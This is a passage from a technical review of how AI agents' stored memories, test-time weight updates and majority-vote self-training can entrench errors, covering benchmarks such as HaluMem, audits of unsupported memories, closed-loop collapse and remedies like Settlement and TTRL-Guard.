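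In MemTxn's own audit, the ordered-word rule accepted all 60 supported statements and rejected all 179 altered ones. A Qwen model checking the same statements accepted 72 of the altered ones. But the alterations were added negations, reordered words and words from outside the source, which the rule is designed to catch. Deleted negations would have been a harder test.

### Where errors enter the memory

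If an agent gives a customer the wrong returns period, a question-answering score doesn't show whether the agent stored the wrong number, missed an update or misread a correct note. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, tests these stages separately. It uses 20 simulated users and about 30,000 rounds of conversation between them and an assistant, all created with language models. The conversations come with 14,948 reference memories and 3,467 questions.

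The extraction test compares what a system stores with the reference memories. The updating test checks whether it replaces facts that have changed, and the last test has GPT-4o answer questions using the system's memory. These are the results for the shorter version of the benchmark, without Mem0's graph version, which scored almost the same as the standard one:

| System | Reference memories stored | Accuracy of everything stored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Wrong or invented answers | Answers missing |
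|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 74% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 94% | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 37% | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 82% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Zep | – | – | 47% | 52% | 55% | 22% | 23% |

Most of the inaccurate memories had no match in the reference list. Mem0's entries were 61% accurate overall and 86% accurate when they matched a reference memory, so the rest must have been about 14% accurate.

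Wrong updates were rare, at about 1% or less for every system, mainly because the systems made so few updates. A system can't replace a fact it never stored, and HaluMem attributes most of the missed updates to this. In a longer version of the benchmark, padded with irrelevant conversations, Mem0 stored only 3% of the reference memories.

HaluMem also tests whether a system mistakes the assistant's words for the user's. In some conversations, the assistant says something false about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. MemOS ignored only 45% of these false statements. Memobase ignored 81%, but it stored few memories of any kind. An agent that stores its own unconfirmed remarks has started a closed loop in which it learns from its own output, even though each memory can be traced to a real line in the transcript.

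MemOS performed best, but GPT-4o graded the results, and some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS. The reference data seem sound, though. Human annotators checked a sample covering more than half of the shorter version's sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct.

### Does the whole memory follow from the history?

A memory can also be false when every fact in it is true. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." To support this memory, the history has to establish three things:

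- The user has moved to Boston and isn't just planning to.
- The user has the new job.
- The job was the reason for the move.

Suppose the user mentioned starting a new job in April and unpacking boxes in Boston in June. The first two claims hold, but she may have moved to be near her parents. Liu and Zhao count a memory $m$ as supported by the evidence $E$ only if every claim in it is supported:

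$$Y(m,E) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\forall o \in \mathcal{O}(m):\ \ell(o,E) = \text{supported}\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{O}(m)$ is the set of claims in the memory, $\ell$ is the label each one receives, and $Y$ is 1 if all the labels are "supported" and 0 otherwise. The Boston memory gets 0 because of the word "because". The agent could still store the move and the job as two separate facts.

#### An audit of 400 memories

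They used a procedure called DerivAudit to apply this rule to 400 unedited memories that two memory-writing systems produced from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. Two language-model runs labelled each memory independently, and a third settled disagreements without being shown which run had given which answer. In a sample that people also reviewed, agreement was 96%.

The labellers judged each memory twice, first with only the passages the writer had cited, then with up to 12 more that a keyword search had found in the earlier conversation. Other stored memories didn't count as evidence, so two memories drawn from the same conversation could not support each other.

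The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51% of the HaluMem ones. In both sets, the wider history supported about 60% of these. A system that checks only citations would therefore reject many valid memories because their citations were inadequate. But 17 to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported even with the wider history.

Many of the published errors are subtle. In one HaluMem conversation, a woman hopes to set up a sports academy, but the memory describes her as already building it. In a LoCoMo conversation, a man named Tim is learning the violin and has played the piano for about four months, but the memory describes him as having learned the violin for four months. The cited passages seemed to support this, and only the wider history showed that the four months referred to the piano.

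In the part of the audit broken down by claim, the history outright contradicted only 4 of 631 claims. ConsistencyGate's tests, which swapped one country for another, therefore measured how well a gate catches a kind of error that memory writers seldom made in this audit.

#### Most unsupported memories still got in

Of the 400 memories, 391 received a definite label; 313 were supported and 78 were not. Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which of them to admit. The models first checked each memory against its citations alone and then against the wider history. For the fullest check, they also received a list of the claims that had to be true.

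| Model | Check | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history and list of claims | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history and list of claims | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
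| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| | Wider history and list of claims | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Qwen let in 60 of the 78 unsupported memories, down from 66, an improvement that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The wider history helped with valid memories whose citations were incomplete. Qwen kept 82.1% of these when given only the citations and 93.8% when given more of the history. With Gemma and Llama, however, the wider history alone also let in more unsupported memories.

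The effect on the resulting memory is small. If the agent stored all 391 memories, 20% would be unsupported. After the fullest check, about 17% would be unsupported with Qwen, 14% with Gemma and 18% with Llama.

#### Plausible parts make a false whole convincing

These failures happen partly because true facts can make an unsupported connection between them look believable. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao spread the parts of a memory across a conversation and left out any support for the connection. Even with a list of the claims to check, Qwen caught only 11.4% of these memories. Depending on the wording of the check, Qwen accepted between 65% and 88% of the false memories when the plausible parts were present, but no more than 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced them.

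Checking each fact separately, a common method for long texts, can make this worse. It splits the Boston memory into "the user moved to Boston" and "the user has a new job", and neither part contains the word "because". On another set of constructed examples, this method caught only 16.5% of unsupported connections with Qwen and none with Gemma or Llama. When the models judged the whole memory at once, Qwen caught 60.8%, Gemma 93.7% and Llama 59.5%.

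#### Stricter checks also lose valid memories

A checker can avoid false memories by rejecting more memories overall, including valid ones. When Gemma used a method that turns a memory into a series of questions, it caught 97.5% of the unsupported connections but kept only 20.5% of the valid memories that needed evidence from several passages.

Requiring every claim to pass will probably exclude some valid memories. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a valid memory with three claims passes 86% of the time ($0.95^3$) and one with seven claims passes 70% of the time ($0.95^7$).

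Liu and Zhao found a much larger effect when they gave the models four more true claims to check alongside a valid memory. The acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, but only from 99.4% to 98.1% with Qwen. They call this accumulated verification noise. However, they took the added claims from other memories of the same conversation without changing the evidence shown to the models. If that evidence didn't cover the added claims, rejection was reasonable, so the experiment may overstate the harm from detailed checking.

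Both kinds of mistake affect later answers. In another test, a model answered questions with a correct memory, a distorted one or none. Its failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted memory than with the correct one, and 93 to 99.5 points higher with no memory. The questions were chosen to depend on that one memory, so these figures show how heavily models rely on what they are given, not how often an ordinary answer would go wrong.

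Rejecting a true memory does less damage if the system has kept the original record, because the agent can still look the fact up. An agent that has stored a false memory has no reason to look. A strict check is therefore easier to justify in a design like Eywa, which keeps its sources, than in one that discards them. The agent also has to repeat the check whenever it rewrites a memory. By the fourth round of consolidation in Liu and Zhao's study, Gemma had altered the timing of an event in 70% of its memories, and Qwen had done so in 91%.

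The study has few examples of some error types, and its results vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. The keyword search may also have missed evidence, so some memories labelled unsupported could be valid.

### When the record itself is wrong

A perfect support check would still accept a memory that accurately repeats a false record. Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that she ordered a blender on 14 June, when she ordered it on 16 June. The agent stores "the blender was ordered on 14 June". The date matches the transcript, the words are in the right order, and a checking model gives the statement the top score. The agent then allows her 30 days instead of 14.

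Joshi acknowledges this limit, and Zhang and Li warn that users may mistake a memory that has passed the gate for a verified fact. Picking the newest version doesn't help either. In one of Cui and colleagues' test cases, an earlier entry lists the film director Cédric Klapisch as a French citizen and a later one lists him as Malaysian. MemTxn's rule makes Malaysian the current answer, although Klapisch is French.

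The agent can avoid part of the problem by storing who said what. "The customer said she ordered the blender on 14 June" is true whatever the actual date, and a later reader can see that the date came from her. The agent still has to check the order database to learn when she placed the order.

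## Updating weights from the agent's own text

An employee who doubts the agent's note about the blender can compare it with the order database. If the agent has trained its weights on the conversation instead, there is no note to compare. Engineers can only choose the text that goes into the update or test the model afterwards, and both are harder when the agent wrote the text.

### Next-token training during use

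Any text can serve as training material for a language model, because each token is the correct answer to the question of what comes next. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and its loss at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t(W) = -\ln p_W(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that came next and $W$ stands for the weights that may change. A training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss $L$ over a stretch of text:

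$$W' = W - \eta \nabla L(W),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Syntactic alignment minimises the same loss but changes only a single vector, which it clears after every episode.

The loss is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If the average loss rises by one nat, the model's probability for the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 30% to 11%.

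*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses these updates to process long documents. The model can look back at only about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on them so that some of their content stays in the weights once they are out of view. The step changes only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of those layers has a second layer beside it that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before deployment.

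Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to predict well while its weights keep changing. Tandon and colleagues therefore also perform the updates during training, and choose starting weights that give a low loss after them. With contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, their 3-billion-parameter model improved with context length as much as a model that attends to the whole context, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a variant in which the changing weights learn to predict the model's internal state at the next position.

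In these examples the text comes from a document, but the method of Tandon and colleagues also trains on what the model writes. After each additional 1,000 tokens, it updates the weights on that text and the model continues writing with the new weights, which creates a closed loop. If the shop's agent writes that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, the next update makes that sentence more likely, whether or not it matches the policy page.

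### A loop that lasts one episode

Wang, Hao and colleagues train an agent's weights during an episode to keep it from getting stuck. One task in ALFWorld, a simulated household, is to put two bars of soap in the bin. Without training, the agent picks up one bar, fails to take the second, puts the first back on the countertop, then does the same with the other bar. It repeats this until the 50-step limit.

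Their method, agentic test-time training (aTTT), updates a small adapter after every five steps. When the training text is the agent's own latest message, this can make matters worse. A stuck agent keeps writing the same sentences, and each update makes them more likely. aTTT therefore reduces the weight of repeated text. Each token's loss is multiplied by

$$w = \max\left(w_{\min}, \frac{1}{1+f}\right),$$

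where $f$ is the number of times its phrase has appeared in earlier updates in the same episode. A phrase here is three tokens long, and if a token belongs to several phrases, the most frequent one counts. A new phrase gets full weight and one seen three times before gets 1/4. The floor $w_{\min}$ is 0.05, which a phrase reaches after 19 appearances.

With aTTT, the agent carries the first bar of soap to the bin and finishes in 14 steps. This example doesn't show the effect of the weighting, though, because the two runs diverge at step 9, when an agent on the default schedule has made only one update. The first update has no earlier text to compare with, so all its tokens have full weight.

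Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on 140 ALFWorld tasks with three random seeds. Without updates, it completed 50.7% of the tasks on average (an appendix gives 51.4%). The table shows its success rate with each of three kinds of training text.

| Training text | All text at full weight | Repetitive updates skipped | aTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own messages | 53.1% | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| Environment's responses | 51.0% | 52.1% | 55.5% |
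| Progress summaries | 52.1% | 54.0% | 54.3% |

An agent trained on its own messages with aTTT solved seven more tasks out of 140 than the agent without updates, a gain of about three standard errors. The weighting accounts for 2.6 points of that gain, which is about one standard error and could be chance, although aTTT also had the highest score with the other two kinds of text.

Two simpler remedies failed on the same model. Putting the progress summaries in the prompt instead of training on them gave 49.3%, and discouraging the model from repeating recent tokens gave 49.7%. On SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix problems in real software repositories, aTTT with progress summaries raised the larger Qwen3.5-27B's score from 57.8% to 62.7%. But the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 1.9% of the ALFWorld tasks without updates, solved at most 5.5% with any version of the training. Wang and colleagues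 conclude that aTTT mostly preserves abilities the model already has.

The method resets the adapter after every episode, so in ALFWorld the closed loop never lasts more than about ten updates. The resets probably contribute as much to the method's safety as the weighting does, because the weighting favors new text whether or not it is true. The first time the shop's agent writes "30 days", the phrase gets full weight even though it is wrong. If the agent has already quoted the correct phrase, "within 14 days", from the June notice in three updates, that phrase gets a quarter of the weight.

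### Keeping the updates for longer

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, ran the loop for much longer. Each stream had 128 chunks of 1,024 tokens. The first eight came from a book, and the model then wrote 105 chunks itself, taking a training step after each one. Luo and colleagues used the other 15, which were later passages from the same book, only to measure the model's loss. After each measurement they restored the model's previous state, so the passage couldn't influence what the model wrote next.

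A matching model also writes 105 chunks and keeps them in its context, but it discards the updates they produce. (Both models keep what they learned from the first eight chunks.) The harm $H$ is the additional rise in loss when the model keeps its updates:

$$H = (L_{\text{last}} - L_{\text{first}}) - (L^{\text{off}}_{\text{last}} - L^{\text{off}}_{\text{first}}),$$

where "off" marks the model that discards them. Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that would have happened anyway, for instance because the end of the book is harder to predict.

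On six books, $H$ was 3.01 nats for a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 for one with 760 million and 0.40 for one with 3 billion. The smallest model's loss began at 3.35 nats and ended at 3.38 if it discarded its updates, or 6.39 if it kept them. At the end of the stream, keeping the updates typically made the correct next token about 20 times less likely for the 125M model, 400 times for the 760M model and 1.5 times for the 3B model.

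Luo and colleagues warn against inferring a trend with model size from three models with different training histories, so the 3B result is not good evidence that larger models are safe. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of books. The same experiment with the 760M model on another set of four books gave a gap of 1.26 nats instead of 6.00.

The two versions had almost the same loss for the first 8,000 generated tokens and separated only later, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports a similar delay in models trained repeatedly on generated data. The models' predictions become less varied while the usual validation scores are still steady.

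The damage also occurs without Tandon and colleagues' special training. Luo and colleagues also updated existing weights in Qwen3-4B with Adam, a standard optimiser. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, training on the model's own text raised the loss by 1.23 nats, while training on human text lowered it by 0.17. With a rate ten times smaller, the harm from the model's own text was too small to distinguish from zero, and human text still lowered the loss by 0.14. The test doesn't show whether the smaller rate prevents the damage or only postpones it beyond 128 chunks.

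#### Where the damage comes from

Generated text might be worse training material than human text. To test this, Luo and colleagues used a setup called Fixed Generation, in which a frozen copy of the original model wrote all the chunks and a second model trained on them. The second model took just as many training steps on generated text, but its updates could no longer affect the text it trained on next. This removed 98.3% of the harm for the 125M model and 98.8% for the 760M model.

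The weights also moved farther from their starting values under Fixed Generation than in the closed loop. They moved farther still when the model trained on human text, even though that training improved its predictions. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor warning sign. If Fixed Generation were used as a remedy, customers would talk to the frozen copy and see none of the improvement.

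The text in the closed loop became extremely repetitive, scoring 0.99 by the end on a measure of repeated four-token sequences, compared with 0.02 for text from the model that discarded its updates. A model with such text in its context predicts badly even if its weights are fine. To separate this effect from damage to the weights, Luo and colleagues used a test they call Recorded Replay. They saved the degraded text and gave it to a model that had adapted on other books, running the model twice from the same state, once only reading the text and once also training on it.

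For the 125M model, having the text in context added 1.61 nats of loss, and training on it added another 2.27. The increase from context should disappear when the text is removed, but the increase from training remains because the weights have changed. For the 3B model, training added 0.19 nats.

Luo and colleagues also examined single updates by making two identical copies of the 125M model during a stream, giving both the same generated chunk and keeping the resulting update in only one. In streams that had kept all their earlier updates, the updated copy predicted the generated chunk better by 0.035 nats and the next human passage worse by 0.038. Nearly any update would therefore pass a test on the text that produced it. Updates also worsened prediction of human text more as the stream went on, by an average of 0.006 nats for an early update and 0.113 for a late one.

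The reason is visible in the gradients. Let $g_{\text{own}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the generated chunk and $g_{\text{human}}$ the gradient on the human passage. For a small plain gradient step, the loss on the human passage changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{human}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{human}} \cdot g_{\text{own}}.$$

If the gradients for the model's own text and for human text point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and training on the model's own text raises the loss on human text. In models that had discarded their earlier updates, the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about −0.005. After a closed loop, the average was about −0.1, so fitting the model's own text worked against predicting human text. The updates that most strongly opposed the human-text gradient tended to do the most harm.

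The damage was also very uneven. In one test, Luo and colleagues replayed passages from 24 generated streams. Training on late passages did 0.75 nats of damage on average, but the median was only 0.006, and every case above 0.5 nats came from the same four streams. If a company ran many copies of such an agent, a few could fail badly while most seemed fine, and a test of one or two copies could easily miss the failures.

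#### Why self-training isn't neutral

One might expect a model to learn nothing from its own text, since the text contains only what the model already predicts. Luo and colleagues give a short derivation of when this holds. If the model draws its next token $x$ from its full distribution $p$, the average update at that position is proportional to

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla \ln p(x) = \nabla \sum_x p(x) = 0,$$

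because probabilities always add up to 1. Most systems, however, first drop the least likely tokens. If $A$ is the set of tokens that remain and $P(A)$ their total probability, the average update is proportional to

$$\sum_{x \in A} \frac{p(x)}{P(A)}\,\nabla \ln p(x) = \nabla \ln P(A).$$

When an agent trains on text sampled from only its most likely tokens, those tokens become more likely and the dropped ones less likely. Suppose the agent gives 60% probability to "30 days", 36% to "14 days" and 4% to other answers. A common sampling setting keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, so it drops the other answers, and training then lowers their probability further. If the shop's true limit is 21 days, the model becomes even less likely to mention it.

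The derivation assumes tiny steps and an unchanging context, so it explains only part of the harm. When the 125M model sampled from its full distribution, the harm fell from 3.01 to 1.45 nats but was still growing at the end. Keeping 99% of the distribution instead of 95% should also have reduced the harm, but it rose slightly, to 3.35 nats.

### Interrupting the loop

Smaller updates do less harm, but the model also learns less from good text. When Luo and colleagues made every update sixteen times smaller, the harm fell by about two thirds and the benefit from human text fell by more than half.

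They also tested a form of repetition weighting, the idea behind aTTT, on a long stream. It reduced the gap between keeping and discarding the updates from 2.89 to 1.56 nats. Shrinking all tokens' weights uniformly left a gap of 2.49 nats, and shrinking them at random left 2.06. Repetition therefore helps identify which tokens to ignore, but more than half of the damage remained. Penalizing repeated tokens during generation worked better in a separate test, reducing the gap from 3.01 to 0.88 nats.

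#### Regular contact with human text

Luo and colleagues then replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with passages from the book and trained the model on both. The table shows how much harm from the generated chunks remained, relative to a stream with no book passages.

| Human chunks among the 105 | Longest run of generated chunks | Harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 33, evenly spaced | 3 | 6% |
| 21, evenly spaced | 4 | 7% |
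| 11, evenly spaced | 8 | 37% |
| 33, in bursts | 12 | 60% |
| 5, evenly spaced | 17 | 87% |
| None | 105 | 100% |

The harm correlates more closely with the longest run of generated text than with the amount of human text. Eleven evenly spaced human passages worked better than three times as many grouped in bursts. Human text also helped when the model read it without training on it. With a book passage in every eighth position, the final loss was 1.57 nats lower than when the model skipped those positions.

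This suggests that the shop's agent should read the policy page and tool results at short intervals instead of in one long session each month. But the experiment supplied the book passages regardless of what the model wrote, while the shop's agent may have to choose to open the policy page.

#### Starting again from the original weights

Engineers can also discard everything the model has learned in deployment at regular intervals. Press and colleagues found that image classifiers did better with a reset every 1,000 steps than with any of the more elaborate methods they tested. When they studied why, they found that their classifier reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had improved, so each reset reduced accuracy only briefly. Accuracy was similar with a reset every 1,000 steps (46.7%) or every 2,000 (46.4%), but lower with one every 125 (42.1%).

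Resets do more harm to a language model that is supposed to remember a long document. In Luo and colleagues' streams, restoring the starting weights every eight chunks removed 94.2% of the gap, but on human text it kept only 44.1% of the benefit of adaptation. Resetting every 32 chunks removed only about a third of the gap, so the interval matters much more here than it did for the classifier.

Resetting only when something seems wrong could preserve more. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, do this for image classifiers. Their method averages the classifier's outputs over a batch of pictures, turns the average into probabilities $\hat p_c$ for the classes $c$, and computes

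$$C = \sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c.$$

$C$ rises when the classifier puts most pictures into a few classes. When $C$ exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. The full method also restores weights that were important earlier. It improved on the best previous result by 44% on the hardest of Press and colleagues' picture streams.

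This alarm suits a stream of varied pictures, where a classifier that labels most of them "dog" has probably failed. It would work poorly for questions of fact, because very concentrated answers may all be correct, as when an agent tells every customer "14 days".

Restoring the weights also leaves the agent's earlier text in place. *SIGMA* (2026) tested a loop that started each round of training from the same base model but used newly generated text. A measure of the outputs' variety still declined slightly over 50 rounds. Similarly, if the shop's agent has saved its mistaken answers as notes, it will read them again after the reset.

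### Testing an update before keeping it

None of these remedies asks whether a particular update is any good. Luo and colleagues' own remedy, Settlement, does so with an independent check. It makes a temporary copy of the model with the update $\delta$ and measures both versions on a human passage $q$ that played no part in producing it. It keeps the update only if the loss doesn't rise:

$$L(q;\, W + \delta) \leq L(q;\, W).$$

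The passage is the next human text to arrive. If none arrives, Settlement uses text it has kept from the start of the stream.

Settlement tests each update on top of those it has already accepted, because updates that help separately can do harm together. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0, and its loss is $(w-1)^2$. Three updates each add 1 to $w$. Any one lowers the loss from 1 to 0, but all three together raise it to 4. Luo and colleagues saw this happen with 113 updates from human text. Each passed the test alone, but applying them all left the model 1.09 nats worse than applying none.

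On the 125M model's own text, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates. The gap to a model that discarded every update fell from 3.18 nats to 0.07, which is not clearly different from zero. For the 760M model, Settlement accepted 18 of 312 updates, and the final result was again not clearly different from discarding them all. Since Settlement rejected nearly all the updates, these results mostly confirm that training on this text had little benefit and that switching it off would have worked as well.

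Settlement is more useful when some of the text is worth learning from. On a stream of human text, settlement accepted 89 of 113 updates and lowered the loss by 0.053 nats, slightly more than the 0.045 from accepting them all. So the low acceptance rate on generated text isn't just due to a tendency to reject updates.

When a system knows who wrote each chunk, it can use a simpler rule and train only on the human text. On a mixed stream, this rule ended with a slightly lower loss than Settlement (3.807 nats against 3.820), but it did worse than Settlement once 39% or more of the labels were wrong. Settlement's loss barely changed even when every label was wrong, and it still accepted all the human chunks and none of the generated ones. This is surprising because Settlement uses the labels to find human passages for its test. The text it had kept from the start of the stream may have protected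 it from the wrong labels.

#### Agents that learn from their own actions

When an agent learns only from its own actions, an authorship label can't separate good updates from bad ones, because the agent is the author of them all. Luo and colleagues tested this case in WebShop, a simulated shop, by training an adapter for Qwen3-4B on the agent's own actions over 900 episodes. After every 25 episodes, a check called Settlement compared the current model with the updated copy on ten other episodes and kept the copy only if its average reward was higher. The reward came from the shop, not from a majority vote among the agent's own answers.

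| Updates from the agent's actions | Purchases exactly right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None kept | 16.0% | 0.331 |
| All kept (closed loop) | 10.5% | 0.436 |
| Frozen copy chooses the actions | 18.0% | 0.372 |
| Settlement | 18.5% | 0.382 |

Settlement kept 10 of 180 batches of updates. It outperformed the agent without updates by about four of the 150 test purchases, and the closed loop by about twelve. Luo and colleagues drew the goals for Settlement's checks and for the final test from the same pool without making sure they were different, so Settlement may have had a small advantage on the test.

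However, the closed loop did best by the measure in the last column, where WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the customer's requirements. The agent seems to have become better at buying roughly suitable products but worse at buying ones that meet every requirement. Settlement's test checks only the average reward, so it could in principle approve an update that causes this change.

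In ALFWorld, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B worked through 274 household tasks and carried its weight updates from one task to the next. Without updates, it completed 86.8% of the last 134 tasks, which used unfamiliar settings. In the closed loop, two of three runs completed none of those 134 tasks. With Settlement, every run completed between 88.1% and 94% of them. Across all 274 tasks, Settlement averaged about 83 to 84%, compared with 82.1% without updates, a difference too small to establish a gain with three runs.

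Wang and colleagues' agent also trained on its own messages in ALFWorld, and it improved. The two experiments use different models and prompts, but the most important difference is probably how long the updates last. Luo and colleagues never reset their agent's adapter, and they multiplied each weight change by 8 or 16. They report no ALFWorld results without this multiplier, so the complete failures may be weak evidence about gentler training.

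Settlement's checks require a lot of computation here. Before each decision, the current model and the updated copy both attempt the same 20 tasks. With 12 decisions in a run, that makes 480 practice attempts to supervise 274 tasks.

### Predicting text is not the same as getting facts right

Most of Luo and colleagues' evidence comes from small models that continue books, and their main measure is how well a model predicts human text. A model that gets three nats worse on this measure is probably useless for facts as well. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes a "fluency-versus-facts divergence" in language models trained on generated text, meaning a model can still write well when its facts have become less reliable.

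A test based on average loss can miss an error in a single fact. Suppose the human passage is the shop's policy page, which is 1,024 tokens long and gives the returns period once. An update lowers the model's probability for "14" from 90% to 1%. The loss at that token rises by $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$ nats, but this adds only 0.0044 nats to the page's average. If the update makes the rest of the page slightly more predictable, the average falls and Settlement keeps the update. If the passage is about delivery times, the test can't detect the error at all. If the passage is an old copy of the policy that gives 30 days, the test favours that outdated answer.

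A more useful check for the shop would be to ask the updated model how long customers have to return an order and compare its answer with the current policy page. The shop would need a question like this for every fact that matters and would have to ask them all again after each update. It would also need to keep the correct answers up to date, and an agent with access to those answers could look up the returns period without training on it.

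## Rewarding an agent when the right answer is unknown

The shop can test an updated agent on the returns period only if it already knows the right answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, trains a model without needing to know the right answer. The model tries the same problem many times and is trained as if its most common answer were correct.

### Training on the majority's answer

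The model writes $N$ responses to a problem, often 64, which end in the answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$. A program finds the most common answer $\hat a$ and gives each response a reward of 1 if it agrees and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

A method such as GRPO then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model votes again in the next round.

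Researchers mostly test majority voting on mathematics problems with short answers that are easy to count. The model usually trains on the same problems it is later scored on, without seeing the solutions. Voting helps because a majority can be more reliable than a single response. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on a question with two possible answers, the majority of 65 independent responses is right about 95% of the time. Training moves the model's single responses toward the majority's answer.

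The same arithmetic works against a model that is right only 40% of the time, since the majority is then wrong about 95% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. With $m$ responses and a probability $\rho$ of being right, the chance that the vote misses the model's own more likely answer is at most

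$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. But if the model's more likely answer is wrong, extra responses only make the vote more likely to pick it.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. Suppose the correct answer is 14 days, and the shop's agent gives it in 40% of its responses and answers 10, 21 and 30 days in 20% each. Then 14 wins the vote. If all the wrong responses were "30 days" instead, 30 would win by 60% to 40%, although the agent would be right just as often.

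GRPO then strengthens this shared mistake. If ten of sixteen responses give the wrong answer, 30 days, and six give the correct one, 14 days, the average reward is 0.625. Each wrong response gets a weight of +0.375 in the update and each correct one gets −0.625, so "30 days" becomes more likely in the next vote.

A unanimous wrong vote looks the same as a unanimous right one, so the votes alone can't reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of error generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method updates more cautiously when the vote is divided. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings, but it isn't designed to correct a mistake that most responses share.

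### The extinction window

A correct answer can lead the vote early in training and still lose later. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training to see how this happens. The extinction window is the early period when the correct answer still wins some votes or holds a sizeable minority, before training suppresses it.

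They found the window by comparing the votes with the true answers, which the training never used. Of the 500 problems in MATH-500, they looked at those that the small model Llama-3.2-3B got worse at or never solved. The correct answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems at first, but almost none by the last third of training.

The flip rate, which measures how often a problem's majority answer changes from one step to the next, is a warning sign that doesn't require the true answers. It rises early in training while several answers are common, then falls as one becomes dominant. For the same model and problems, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after the rate collapsed. The flip rate fell before the drop in accuracy was visible.

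Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems became "degraded" and 0.7% were "learned". A problem counts as degraded if the model solved it at least half the time and its success rate then fell by more than 20 points. It counts as learned if its success rate rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Lin and colleagues conclude that training corrupted 31 times as many problems as it taught, but this ratio exaggerates the imbalance because a problem that went from 20% to 90% isn't in either group.

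#### Intervening before the window closes

Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to the training. It reduces the reward when a problem's majority answer keeps changing. While the vote is still contested, it also gives a small reward to any non-majority answer with a large enough share of the votes. Once the votes on a contested problem have settled on one answer, it skips most further updates on that problem.

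These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, where the damage was greatest:

| Outcome | Majority vote | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 53.8% | 24.0% |
| Smaller decline from a middling success rate | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Reliably right throughout | 2.8% | 32.0% |
| Learned | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Wrong throughout | 36.4% | 35.2% |

TTRL-Guard prevented much of the damage, but the number of problems counted as "learned" rose only from one to four. Compared with ordinary voting, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for this model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

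The outcome counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. In the majority-vote run, accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, so it ended at 37% or lower. Even if the other groups contributed as much as they could, final accuracy would be at most about a third. Yet the reported score is 52.1%, up from 43.9% before training. Perhaps the score comes from the best checkpoint and the counts from the last one. If so, stopping earlier might have avoided some of the damage even without TTRL-Guard.

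The flip rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so TTRL-Guard may skip useful updates as well as harmful ones. Lin and colleagues recommend it for problems that the model initially solves 30 to 70% of the time, and they warn that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. Such tuning is difficult in a deployment where nobody has the answers.

### Giving checked answers more votes

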